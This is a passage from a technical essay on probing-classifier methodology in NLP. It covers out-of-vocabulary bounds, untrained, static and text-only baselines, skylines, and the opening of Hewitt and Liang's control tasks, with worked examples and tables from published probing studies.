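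Their other results suggest the opposite. A probe on layer 0, where the vector depends only on the piece of text at that position, also reached 88%, and a probe on the full vector at layer 30 reached 92%. Zhang and Bowman found that layer 0 and a lookup table agree when labels are plentiful, so layer 0 can roughly replace the missing lookup table. On that reading, word identity accounts for most of the accuracy, and context removes about a third of the remaining errors. The random tags show only that the probe has difficulty memorising arbitrary labels, whereas a local majority baseline would have measured how well a word predicts its real tag.

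## Out-of-vocabulary rates: words the probe never saw in training

The local majority baseline gives each word its most common training label, so it can only guess when a word does not occur in the training data. A probe still receives a vector for such a word and may label it correctly. It can therefore beat the baseline without doing any better on words seen in training. To judge how much of a gain could come from unseen words, a reader needs the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate, the share of test tokens whose word type does not occur in the probe's training data.

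In the example from the previous section, the test set had 90 seen and ten unseen tokens, and the local baseline labelled 83 of the seen and three of the unseen ones correctly. Suppose a probe scores 90%, four points more than the baseline. It may have labelled 83 seen and seven unseen tokens correctly. Its whole gain then comes from words on which the baseline guessed, and it may have used no context at all, for instance if the vectors of new nouns lie close to those of familiar nouns. Or it may have labelled 87 seen and three unseen tokens correctly. It then correctly labelled at least four of the seven seen tokens whose label is unusual for their word, which no rule based on word identity could do without mislabelling others. Both probes make 29% fewer errors than the baseline, but only the second improves on seen words.

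OOV rates vary with language and corpus size. *Modeling Composite Labels for Neural Morphological Tagging* (Tkachenko and Sirts, 2018) lists them for 69 corpora from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks in many languages. In an English treebank with about 205,000 training tokens, 9.1% of the test tokens are new. A Finnish treebank with 163,000 training tokens has a rate of 23.7%, because Finnish words have many more inflected forms. More training data lowers the rate. The largest Czech treebank, with 1.2 million training tokens, has a rate of 7.0%, while a small one with 27,000 has a rate of 17.2%. But some forms remain rare in any corpus of ordinary size. Huck and colleagues, cited by Belinkov and colleagues, found only one form of the Czech word for "kneecap" in a corpus of 50,000 sentences and needed 50 million sentences to find them all.

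### Dividing the gain between seen and unseen words

Let $u$ be the OOV rate and $G$ the probe's accuracy minus the baseline's. Let $g_{\text{seen}}$ and $g_{\text{unseen}}$ be the same difference on seen and unseen words alone. Each overall accuracy is an average over the two groups, weighted by their size, so

$$G = (1-u)\, g_{\text{seen}} + u\, g_{\text{unseen}}$$

In the example, the first probe gains nothing on seen words and 40 points on unseen ones, for an overall gain of $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 40 = 4$ points. The second gains 4.4 points on seen words and nothing on unseen ones, so its overall gain is also about 4 points.

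A published result usually gives only $G$ and $u$, but these are enough for a bound. No classifier can gain more than 100 points on unseen words, so they contribute at most $u$ to the overall gain, and the rest must come from seen words:

$$(1-u)\, g_{\text{seen}} \;\ge\; G - u$$

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the baseline gets every unseen word wrong and the probe gets every one right. If the baseline's accuracy on unseen words is $b$, those words can add at most $u(1-b)$ to the probe's gain over the baseline, which is seven points in the example. A gain of four points is below that, so all of it could still come from unseen words, even under the tighter bound.

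### The bound applied to translation models

In their 2019 study of translation models, Belinkov and colleagues reported OOV rates alongside their baselines for several tasks. One task is supertagging, in which a word's tag describes the phrases it combines with. The supertag of "in", for example, shows that it takes a noun phrase on its right to form a prepositional phrase. The study's English data has 1,272 supertags. Other tasks are semantic tagging and labeling syntactic and semantic dependencies. The table gives percentages and percentage points, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

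| Task | Probe | Local majority | OOV rate | Gain | Minimum from seen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertags, English | 91.9 | 72.1 | 6.9 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| Semantic tags, English | 93.4 | 84.2 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Syntactic dependencies, English | 93.4 | 67.1 | 5.9 | 26.3 | 20.4 |
| Syntactic dependencies, German | 91.5 | 69.0 | 10.3 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Syntactic dependencies, French | 94.4 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 22.0 | 11.1 |
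| Syntactic dependencies, Czech | 91.8 | 68.6 | 12.9 | 23.2 | 10.3 |
| Syntactic dependencies, Russian | 89.6 | 59.4 | 21.7 | 30.2 | 8.5 |
| Semantic dependencies, English | 81.5 | 57.3 | 6.3 | 24.2 | 17.9 |
| Semantic dependencies, Czech | 87.8 | 63.1 | 12.1 | 24.7 | 12.6 |

If the OOV rates count the right items, unseen words cannot explain the whole gain in any row. In Russian, however, more than two thirds of the gain could come from unseen words, about which the baseline had little information. Russian has the largest gain on syntactic dependencies, but the smallest part that must come from words seen in training.

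The semantic results are less certain because the study's text reports lower accuracies than its table. The text gives 91.4% for English semantic tags, 85% for Czech semantic dependencies and 80% for English ones. With these figures, the minimum from seen words falls to 3.1 points for the semantic tags, 9.8 for Czech dependencies and 16.4 for English ones.

### Words and pairs of words

The bound holds only if the OOV rate counts the items that the baseline labels, which for dependencies are pairs of a head and a modifier. The study's main text does not define the OOV rate for this task, but the rate almost certainly counts words. A pair is new whenever either of its words is new, so the rate for pairs must be at least as high as the rate for modifiers. Tkachenko and Sirts found that 26.4% of the test words in a Russian treebank from the same collection were new, so a rate of 21.7% for pairs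 is hardly possible on similar data.

A rate for words can still support the bound, but the conclusion is weaker. Every word in a dependency tree except the root modifies exactly one head, so the rate for words is roughly the share of relations with a new modifier. At least 8.5 points of the Russian gain then come from relations whose modifier occurs in the training data. Many of these pairs of head and modifier are probably still new, and for new pairs the baseline ignores the head. A probe that can tell from the head's vector whether the head is a verb or a noun has an advantage on these new pairs, even if neither word's vector contains anything about the rest of the sentence.

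Showing a gain on relations in which both words are familiar would also require knowing how often the heads are new. If heads were new as often as modifiers, and independently of them, about 39% of the Russian relations would contain a new word. That is more than the gain of 30.2 points, so the bound would not guarantee any gain on the other relations. In English, about 11% of relations would contain a new word, which would leave almost 15 points of the gain.

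### New to the probe or new to the model

A word can be new to the probe, new to the model, or both. A translation model may have processed a word thousands of times, and so have a well-trained vector for it, even though none of the probe's labelled sentences contain it. The probe's training data may also contain words that are missing from the model's vocabulary. A model with one vector per word gives all of these the same "unknown word" vector, so the probe cannot distinguish them, however many labelled examples it receives.

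Calculating the bound requires the rate of words that are new to the probe, but papers do not always specify which out-of-vocabulary rate they report. For morphological tagging, Belinkov and colleagues give the following percentage rates for the test sets of the translation models and of the probes.

| Test set | German | Czech | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3.42 | 6.46 | 6.86 | 0.82 |
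| Probe | 4.42 | 6.13 | 6.61 | 2.09 |

The translation models trained on up to 2.5 million sentence pairs, and the probes trained on fewer than 15,000 sentences. If each rate referred to its own training data, the probes' rates should be far higher, but in Czech and Russian they are slightly lower. Both rows therefore probably count words outside the translation model's vocabulary, which has to be limited in size for computational reasons.

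The OOV rate matters when the gain is small. On German part of speech, the probe scored 5.6 points above the local baseline. With an OOV rate of 4.4%, at least 1.2 of those points would come from seen words. If more than 5.6% of the test words were new to the probe, the whole gain could come from unseen words. On French morphology the gain was only 3.5 points, and the study gives no OOV rate for that test set.

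The rates for the other tasks may refer to the model's vocabulary too. For dependencies, they can be checked against rates from Tkachenko and Sirts, who counted words missing from a treebank's training section, where a probe gets its labels. Their rates were 26.4% for Russian, 11.7% for German and 9.1% for English. At these rates, relations with a familiar modifier still account for at least 3.8, 10.8 and 17.2 points of the gain, respectively. These are only estimates, because the two studies may have used different releases and test sections. The supertag result is also fairly safe, since its gain of 19.8 points would exceed the OOV rate even if that rate were nearly three times the published one. The semantic tag result is less secure, because with an OOV rate above 9.2%, familiar words would no longer have to account for any of the gain.

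### Types, tokens and unseen labels

An OOV rate can also count types instead of tokens. New words are mostly rare, so they make up a larger share of the word list than of the running text. The Kazakh treebank listed by Tkachenko and Sirts is an extreme case, with 547 training tokens of 343 types. In its test section, 71.9% of the 10,142 tokens are new. At least 92.5% of the 4,559 test types are new, because at most 343 can occur in the training data. The bound needs the rate by token because accuracy is a share of tokens. A rate by type would normally make the bound too conservative.

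Test data can contain new labels as well as new words. In the same treebank, 2,371 test tokens, or 23%, have a full morphological tag that never occurs in the training data. A probe with one output for each training label cannot get any of these right, and neither can the baseline. The problem is negligible in most larger treebanks (144 of 21,070 test tokens in Finnish), but one Swedish treebank has 875 such tokens out of 15,029, which limits the accuracy of every classifier of this kind to about 94%.

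### What spelling contributes

Belinkov and colleagues (2017) measured how much spelling helps with new words by comparing two Arabic encoders from Arabic–Hebrew translation models. One learned a separate vector for each word, and the other computed word vectors from characters. The part-of-speech probe reached 78.2% with the word-based encoder and 92.5% with the character-based one, a gap of 14.3 points that grew to 37.6 on unseen words. For full morphological tags, the gap was 14.5 points overall and 32.7 on unseen words.

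The formula for $G$ works for any two classifiers, including these. Unseen words could account for the whole 14.3 points only if they made up 38% of the test tokens. If they made up 10%, they would contribute 3.8 points and seen words the other 10.5. Spelling therefore probably helps with many words that occur in the training data. This fits the study's other results, in which the character-based model's advantage shrinks gradually as words become more frequent. A word that occurs once is nearly as hard for the word-based model as one that never occurs, so a plot of accuracy against frequency is more informative than a single division into seen and unseen. Both studies by Belinkov and colleagues provide such a plot.

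The errors suggest that the character-based encoder uses prefixes and suffixes. Arabic writes the definite article as a prefix, "Al-", and marks many plurals with suffixes. The word-based encoder's probe often mistook nouns with the article for nouns without it, while the character-based encoder's probe hardly ever did. A correct label on an unseen word may come from a prefix or suffix, so it is not by itself evidence that the encoder used the surrounding sentence.

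The study does not specify whether "unseen" words were missing from the probe's training data or the model's. The figures above come from a hand-tagged Arabic treebank, while the encoders were trained on transcripts of TED talks. When the researchers trained and tested their probes on automatically tagged TED text, the same two encoders differed by only 6.3 points. For German encoders, the difference fell from 6.9 points on the hand-tagged corpus to 1.1 on TED text. A likely reason is that the treebanks contain many words that the word-based models never learned. But the TED data also had several times as many labelled training words, which would help the word-based probes too.

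### Scoring seen and unseen words separately

An experimenter who has the probe's predictions can score seen and unseen words separately and does not need a bound. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, did this for multilingual BERT, a transformer that Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They trained linear probes on 800 sentences per language to predict dozens of grammatical features at once, such as case, number and tense. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predicted features that are correct with the share of correct features that the probe finds. They reasoned that a probe that memorises words should do worse on unseen words, while one that reads features from the vectors should do about equally well on both groups.

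The gap between seen and unseen words was largest in Spanish and Afrikaans, the languages with the most training tokens. Some Hebrew and Turkish probes scored higher on unseen words than on seen ones. Shapiro and colleagues also trained one probe jointly on six languages. Its gap tended to be smaller than that of the single-language probes in Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish, larger in Spanish, and similar in Afrikaans. Shapiro and colleagues took the smaller gaps as a sign that the joint probe memorised less.

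A small gap is ambiguous because a probe can narrow it by getting worse on seen words, so both scores matter as well as the difference. The joint probe was also less accurate overall. At the sixth layer it scored 0.76 in Turkish and 0.87 in Croatian, while the separate probes scored 0.83 and 0.92. Seen words also include most pronouns, articles and auxiliaries, which are often ambiguous, while unseen words are mostly nouns, names, verbs and adjectives, many with regular endings. A probe may therefore score higher on unseen words just because they are easier to label.

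Shapiro and colleagues also tested their probes on languages the probes had not been trained on, where nearly every word is new. The Hebrew probe reached an F1 score of 0.56 on Arabic, the best result of any single-language probe. The two languages use different scripts, so the probe cannot have recognised Arabic words from its training data. The Croatian probe reached 0.70 on Slovenian, but these languages share some words, including auxiliary verbs such as "je" and "bi", and the probe did especially well on the verb moods that these words mark.

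### Subword vocabularies

Current language models build words from subword pieces, so almost no words are out of vocabulary for the model. The probe's OOV rate does not change, because it depends only on the labelled data, but the probe may have seen pieces of a new word in other words. If the probe receives the vector of the last piece, and that piece is a common ending such as "ing", it has already trained on many words with the same ending. Unless the lookup table has a suffix guesser, part of the probe's gain over the table then comes from those examples.

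How much a piece helps depends on where the vocabulary cuts the word. Morfessor, a program designed to find units of meaning, cuts "shooting" into "shoot" and "ing", but byte-pair encoding does not. A 2019 study by Belinkov and colleagues found that translation models using Morfessor's pieces gave much better morphological tagging than those using byte-pair encoding, especially in Czech and Russian. On rare and unseen words, character models did best, followed by Morfessor, byte-pair encoding and whole words.

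### Dividing the data by word

An experimenter can also put all occurrences of a word in either the training set or the test set, instead of separating seen from unseen words after the fact. The OOV rate is then 100%, and the local baseline becomes the global one because its table contains none of the test words. A probe cannot succeed on this test by memorising which words take which labels.

The split between training and test data has to keep related forms of a word together. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the meaning categories of vocabulary items in Pythia-160M, a small open model, from the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. The probes train on two thirds of the items and are tested on the other third, so every test item is new. But the vocabulary has separate items for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it, and these can end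 up on different sides of the split. The study therefore repeats the probe with a split by lemma, the dictionary form that such variants share.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) splits its data by lemma throughout. Its probes predict relations between pairs of words, such as whole and part. If "body" and "leg" are a training pair, no test pair may contain "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". The experiment repeats the split several times with different lemmas held out. This test is strict, but it excludes some data, because a pair with one held-out lemma and one training lemma can go into neither set. With a tenth of the lemmas held out and words paired at random, this would exclude about 18% of the pairs in each round.

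For whole sentences, an experimenter can hold out the words that carry the contrast. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed the open model OLMo-2 1B for the moral character of an action. In one set of 200 sentence pairs, the verb stays the same and one or two mild words decide the case. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. A classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained reached 63% on these pairs, against 50% for guessing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained the probe on three of the four sentence constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words with the others. The probe transferred. Recognising individual words cannot explain this, but similarities in meaning between the words might. One construction uses "protect" and "humiliate" and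 another uses "safe" and "hurt", so a probe that had learned only to separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones could label both pairs.

Dividing the data by word prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising each word's label, but it doesn't show that the vectors contain context, because a new word's vector may resemble those of familiar words with the same label. It also works poorly for articles, pronouns and other classes with few members. If most of the articles are in the test set, the probe has almost no examples to learn the class from. To test for context, it is better to divide the data by sentence, as usual, and compare the probe with the local baseline only on words seen in training.

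## Comparing with untrained models, static word vectors and the text itself

A probe that beats the local majority baseline on familiar words must be using context, but even an untrained network can supply some context. Researchers therefore need other comparisons to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model learned, and they mainly use three.

An untrained baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the same architecture with random weights. If the probe scores higher on the trained model, the architecture and the probe alone cannot explain the difference.

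A static baseline is a probe on vectors that do not depend on context, such as a separate set of word vectors or the model's own layer 0. If higher layers score better than this baseline, neither word identity nor similarity between words explains the difference, so context must contribute.

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but with the text as input instead of the model's vectors. It may use word counts or be a small network. If the probe scores higher, the vectors provide something that this classifier could not learn from the text with those labels. The vectors still cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text.

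### Why a random network can support a good probe

Zhang and Bowman made their untrained encoder by drawing every weight at random from between −0.1 and 0.1 and setting the biases to zero. Their networks are LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory cell. Gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old content the cell keeps and how much new content it adds. With such small weights and no biases, every gate is about half open. If we leave out a smaller term for the network's previous output, the cell's content after word $t$ is roughly

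$$c_t \approx \tfrac12\, c_{t-1} + \tfrac12\, U x_t = \tfrac12\, U x_t + \tfrac14\, U x_{t-1} + \tfrac18\, U x_{t-2} + \dots$$

where $x_t$ is the random vector of word $t$ and $U$ is a random matrix. The cell therefore holds a weighted sum of the current word and the words before it, and each step back halves a word's weight. A second network, reading from right to left, does the same for the words that follow. Random vectors with hundreds of numbers are nearly at right angles to each other, so a probe can work out which nearby words went into the sum. It can then learn that "run" is a verb after "to" and a noun after "the".

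Engineers used this effect before probing existed. In reservoir computing, they leave a recurrent network's weights random and train only a classifier on its output, for example to recognise speech or predict a time series.

A probe on a random network has to learn each combination of words separately, because nothing makes the vector for "the run" resemble the one for "a walk". Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising such combinations, so they tested whether the vectors contained the information needed to do so. They trained probes to identify a word from the vector at another position, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes on untrained encoders did this better than probes on any trained encoder. The first layer was best for immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant words.

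The untrained baseline is much weaker when the input does not identify the words. Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues (2024) probed a speech model trained on 7,000 hours of spoken French in *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* Each of the model's vectors covers about 25 milliseconds of sound, and the same word sounds different each time someone says it. They averaged the vectors within each word's time span and trained a linear probe to choose among 20 parts of speech. With random weights the probe averaged 24%, while the best layer of the trained model reached 65.5%. For predicting how many words away a word's grammatical head is, the figures were 35% and 52%. On this second task, the last layers of the trained model did no better than random ones.

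### Fewer labels separate trained from untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman compared how much syntax LSTMs learn from four training tasks: language modelling, English–German translation, predicting a neighbouring sentence and reproducing the input sentence. The training text came from the same sources throughout and ranged from one million to 63 million sentences. They then used a multilayer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units to probe for part of speech and for supertags, which describe the phrases a word combines with.

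The table compares the untrained encoder with a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. It gives the accuracy, in per cent, of each encoder's best contextual layer.

| Task and labels used | Local majority | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
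| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, the untrained encoder is 3.1 points behind the trained one on part of speech and 7.7 behind on supertags. Its gain over the local baseline, a lookup table, is 56% of the trained encoder's gain on part of speech and 64% on supertags. A researcher who compared the trained encoder only with the lookup table would attribute the whole gain to training, which is more than twice the trained encoder's lead over the untrained one.

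With 1% of the labels, the gap widens to more than 20 points on both tasks. The untrained encoder falls below the lookup table, and on part of speech it also falls below its own layer 0, which reaches 79.5%. Mixing in the neighbours now lowers accuracy, because the probe has too few examples to learn what the mixtures mean. The trained encoder loses only two points on part of speech. A probe trained on its representations of about 500 labelled sentences is better than one trained on the untrained encoder's representations of all of them. Memorised word combinations can hardly explain this, since 500 sentences contain only a small share of the combinations in the test set.

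Most of the benefit came from a small part of the training data. A bidirectional language model trained on one million sentences reached 96.4% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging when the classifier used all the labels, and training on 62 million more sentences added half a point.

The untrained network must also have access to the same part of the sentence as the trained one. Zhang and Bowman trained another language model that reads only from left to right. Even with 63 million training sentences, its supertag accuracy was 84.9%, slightly below that of the untrained encoder, which reads in both directions. A supertag often depends on later words, which a left-to-right model has not yet read, so this comparison measures the effect of reading direction more than the effect of training.

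### Layers and training tasks in translation models

In a 2019 study, Belinkov and colleagues found that their probes predicted dependency labels better from higher layers of a trained translation encoder. To check whether stacking recurrent layers could produce this pattern without any learning, they also probed encoders with random weights. Accuracy in these untrained encoders improved from layer 0 to layer 1 but then fell sharply with each further layer, so stacking alone did not produce the pattern.

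Probes for part of speech and morphology usually do best on the first layer, but the architecture, rather than training, may be responsible for much of this pattern. Zhang and Bowman found that part-of-speech probes also do better on the first layer than the second in untrained LSTMs, by 93.8% to 90.3% in one case.

We cannot tell from an untrained baseline whether the training task mattered or whether any training would have worked as well. To find out, Belinkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network of the same design that reproduces the English input instead of translating it. On dependency labels, the autoencoder reached about 80% at layer 4, its best layer, while the translation encoders reached 88%. The gap grew with each layer.

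The results for semantic tags were similar. The autoencoder's accuracy fell from 84.5% at layer 1 to 82.1% at layer 4, which was less than a point above its layer 0 accuracy, while the translation encoders ended between 88.1% and 88.6%. Yet the autoencoder reproduced its input almost perfectly, scoring 96.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. A network can copy a sentence by passing on its words without representing how they relate to each other.

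Layer 0 served as the static baseline for dependency labels. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the distance between the two words grew. In the lower contextual layers, accuracy still fell by up to 25% with distance, but in the higher layers it fell by less than 5%. Vectors for two words in isolation contain little information about whether and how a sentence connects them, so context can help with this task.

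### Is the untrained baseline too strong?

One objection is that subtracting an untrained score from a trained one undervalues training. A probe on random vectors may label a word correctly because it has memorised a combination, while a probe on trained vectors may do so because the model has grouped similar contexts together. The subtraction cancels both successes, so training gets no credit for the second. The word-identity experiment supports this objection. Trained encoders were worse than untrained ones at preserving neighbouring words but better at tagging, so evidently some of their accuracy is achieved in a different way.

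Another objection is that the baseline measures the wrong thing, because an untrained score depends on the architecture, the size of the random weights, the number of labels and the probe's ability to memorise, none of which is a fact about the trained model. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, for example, untrained encoders beat every autoencoder on both tasks with all the labels, but lost to every autoencoder with 1% of them. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that the autoencoders had learned nothing useful for tagging.

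Both objections are good reasons not to treat the difference in accuracy as the amount a model has learned, but they do not justify the original inference. If an untrained encoder reaches 93.8%, a trained model's score of 93.8% is not evidence of learning, however the model achieves it. Showing learning requires a result that the random network cannot reproduce, such as the accuracy with few labels or the rise in dependency accuracy with depth.

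### Static vectors and a small network in 42 languages

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) combined several of these comparisons in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the tense of an English verb or the case of a Finnish noun. Each task has 2,000 training sentences, each with one target word. The target words in the test set do not occur as targets in the training set, so memorizing the training words' labels would not help.

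They probed multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a larger transformer of the same kind, and used two main baselines. The static baseline was fastText, which builds a word's vector from the character sequences in it. The text-only baseline was a small recurrent network that read each sentence character by character and was trained only on the 2,000 sentences. It had about 40,000 parameters, roughly as many as the probe.

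Average accuracy across all tasks was 83.3% for fastText, 85.0% for the character network, 90.4% for multilingual BERT and 91.8% for XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa's probe made 45% fewer errors than the character network. The advantage over static vectors varied greatly by task. It was 20 points for adjective case (90.5% against 70.3%) but less than two for verb number, since a verb's own form usually shows whether it is singular or plural.

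Acs and colleagues also reported that probes worked significantly better on the trained models than on randomly initialised ones. To find out where the useful information came from, they trained and tested the probes on altered sentences. In one test they shuffled all the words except the target, and in others they replaced words with a mask symbol. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Sentence | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character network |
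|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Other words shuffled | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Two words hidden on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Target word hidden | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |

Shuffling the words reduces multilingual BERT's lead over the character network from 5.4 points to 1.2, and XLM-RoBERTa's from 6.8 to 2.7. Most of what pretraining adds on these tasks therefore depends on normal word order. However, neither transformer was trained on shuffled text, so part of the loss may come from their vectors getting worse in general.

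Hiding the target word instead widens the lead, to 15.6 and 19.8 points. Both transformers were trained extensively to predict hidden words from context, whereas the character network had only 2,000 sentences from which to learn this.

A further analysis measured how much each position in the sentence contributes to the probe's accuracy. In the trained transformers, the words before the target contributed about 40% more than the words after it. Randomly initialised versions had no such asymmetry. The architecture doesn't inherently favour either direction, so the models must have learned the difference from their training text.

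### Word counts as a baseline

For properties of a whole text, the simplest text-only baseline counts words. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word predicts each label.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) used this baseline in *From Encoding to Generation*, a study of emotion in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They averaged the model's vectors over each of 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. The best probe, on layer 11, identified the emotion in 63.6% of the test descriptions. Guessing would give 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%. A classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%, so the words alone account for 45 of the 54 points by which the probe beats guessing.

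The remaining nine points could come from pretrained information about which words have similar meanings. A word-count classifier has to learn "pissed" and "furious" separately, while a pretrained model may already have similar vectors for them. Layer 0 helps test this explanation because it has pretrained vectors for individual tokens but no context. Its probe scored 54.5%, about the same as word counts, so word similarity seems to add little on its own. The later layers probably contribute by combining information from different words.

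The probe's advantage over word counts varied between pairs of emotions. It distinguished "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, against 87.5% for word counts, but scored only 60.3% on "afraid" and "terrified", against 61.4%. Bollepally and colleagues can therefore claim more than word recognition for broad distinctions, but not for this fine one.

### Safe and unsafe prompts

A text-only baseline matters especially for probes meant to detect harmful requests, since these often contain telltale words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in both the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe prompt "How can I kill a person?"

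Tsatsos measured performance with the AUC, here the chance that a random unsafe prompt outscores a random safe one. With $n_1$ unsafe prompts scoring $s_i$ and $n_0$ safe prompts scoring $r_j$, it is the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} \sum_{j=1}^{n_0} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > r_j] + \tfrac12\, \mathbf{1}[s_i = r_j] \Big)$$

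Suppose three unsafe prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt, so the AUC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold above which a prompt counts as unsafe, so a good AUC does not guarantee that any particular threshold works well.

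In each round of testing, Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, reached AUCs from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Prompt length alone reached an AUC of 0.508.

The same increase in separation between the classes raises AUC less when AUC is already high. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the class means are $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$ standard deviations apart, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The text-only score then corresponds to a distance of about 0.86 and the probes' scores to distances between 1.65 and 2.10, roughly twice as far or more.

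The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on prompts that other people had written by a different method. Tsatsos retrained both on all 450 XSTest prompts, using one fixed layer per model for the probes, and tested them on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The text-only classifier's score fell to 0.640 and the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes' lead was 0.15 to 0.20 on the original prompts but only 0.03 to 0.20 on the new ones, because their scores fell more than the text-only classifier's.

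At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless ones, so they were evidently reacting in part to how harmful a prompt sounds. Tsatsos recommends reporting a text-only baseline with every probe, and doing so on at least one dataset that was not used to train the probe.

A probe may outperform word counts only because a language model represents the prompt better than word counts do. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used a stronger baseline, a probe on a separate, smaller language model. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B predicted, before the model began to answer, whether it would ask a clarifying question, with 87% balanced accuracy over 100 prompts. The same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model, which had not written any of the answers, reached 72%. Ambiguous prompts make clarifying questions more likely,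 and a small model can represent ambiguity too. The remaining gap might reflect the larger model's own tendencies, but as Jalal-Kamali notes, part of it may arise because a larger model represents the same prompt in more detail.

### Skylines

The baselines above set a minimum for a probe to beat, and a skyline sets an approximate maximum. A skyline is only useful if it comes from a comparable system. Belinkov and colleagues trained a network to tag German parts of speech, and it reached 98.3%, compared with 94.0% for the probe on their translation model. The tagger learned from tags on the whole translation corpus, about 2.5 million sentences, while the probe had fewer than 15,000 labelled sentences. The tagger was also a full recurrent network, while the probe was a logistic regression. The gap of 4.3 points therefore reflects extra labels and a stronger classifier as well as any shortcoming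 of the translation model's vectors.

The skyline of 95.4% given earlier is a fairer comparison, because it comes from a probe on the tagger's vectors that used the same small set of labels. It reduces the gap to 1.4 points. This comparison still favours the tagger, because its vectors come from a network optimised for tags.

For other tasks, researchers often have to use a published system for comparison, and a probe can exceed its score. Acs and colleagues ran Stanza, a widely used set of language-processing tools, on all their languages except Albanian. Stanza averaged 91.4%, and probes on XLM-RoBERTa averaged 91.8%. On the gender of proper nouns, Stanza scored 70.4% and the probes scored 76.5%.

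## Telling the probe's learning from the model's: control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless representation, meaning one from which the input text could be reconstructed. For example, the text itself, written as numbers, is a lossless representation. A large network trained on it with part-of-speech labels becomes a good tagger, but all the grammatical analysis happens in that network.

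*Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (Hewitt, 2024) illustrates the problem with a comparison from neuroscience. Neurons in the eye carry the information that a lion is in view, but only at a very low level, while neurons deeper in the brain represent it at a higher level. A powerful enough classifier could detect the lion from either set, because it could do the brain's later processing itself.

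Testing the probe on new sentences does not rule out memorisation, because most of their words appeared in the training data and memorising each word's label still helps.

### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a second task that it can solve only by memorising. This control task has the same words and the same set of labels as the linguistic task, but every word type receives one label at random, and every token of that type keeps it. For the two sentences "They run the shop" and "We enjoyed the run", a control task might look like this:

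| Word | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | noun |
| run | verb | article |
| the | article | verb |
| shop | noun | verb |
| We | pronoun | noun |
| enjoyed | verb | pronoun |
| the | article | verb |
| run | noun | article |

"Run" has a different real tag in each sentence but the same control label in both. "Shop" and "the" share a control label by chance, so learning one does not help with the other. The language model cannot have learned these labels from its training text, because the experimenter invented them afterwards. To do well, a probe must identify each vector's word and recall that word's label.

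Now suppose the test sentence is "They enjoyed the garden". A probe with a perfect memory labels the first three words correctly, but it has never seen "garden" and can only guess. If $u$ is the out-of-vocabulary rate and $q$ is the probability of the most likely control label, the ceiling on control accuracy is

$$A_{\text{max}} = (1-u) + u\,q$$

With four equally likely labels, the ceiling for this sentence is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 81%. In their tagging experiments, Hewitt and Liang sampled control labels at the same frequencies as the real tags, so $q$ is roughly the share of the most common tag.

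Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

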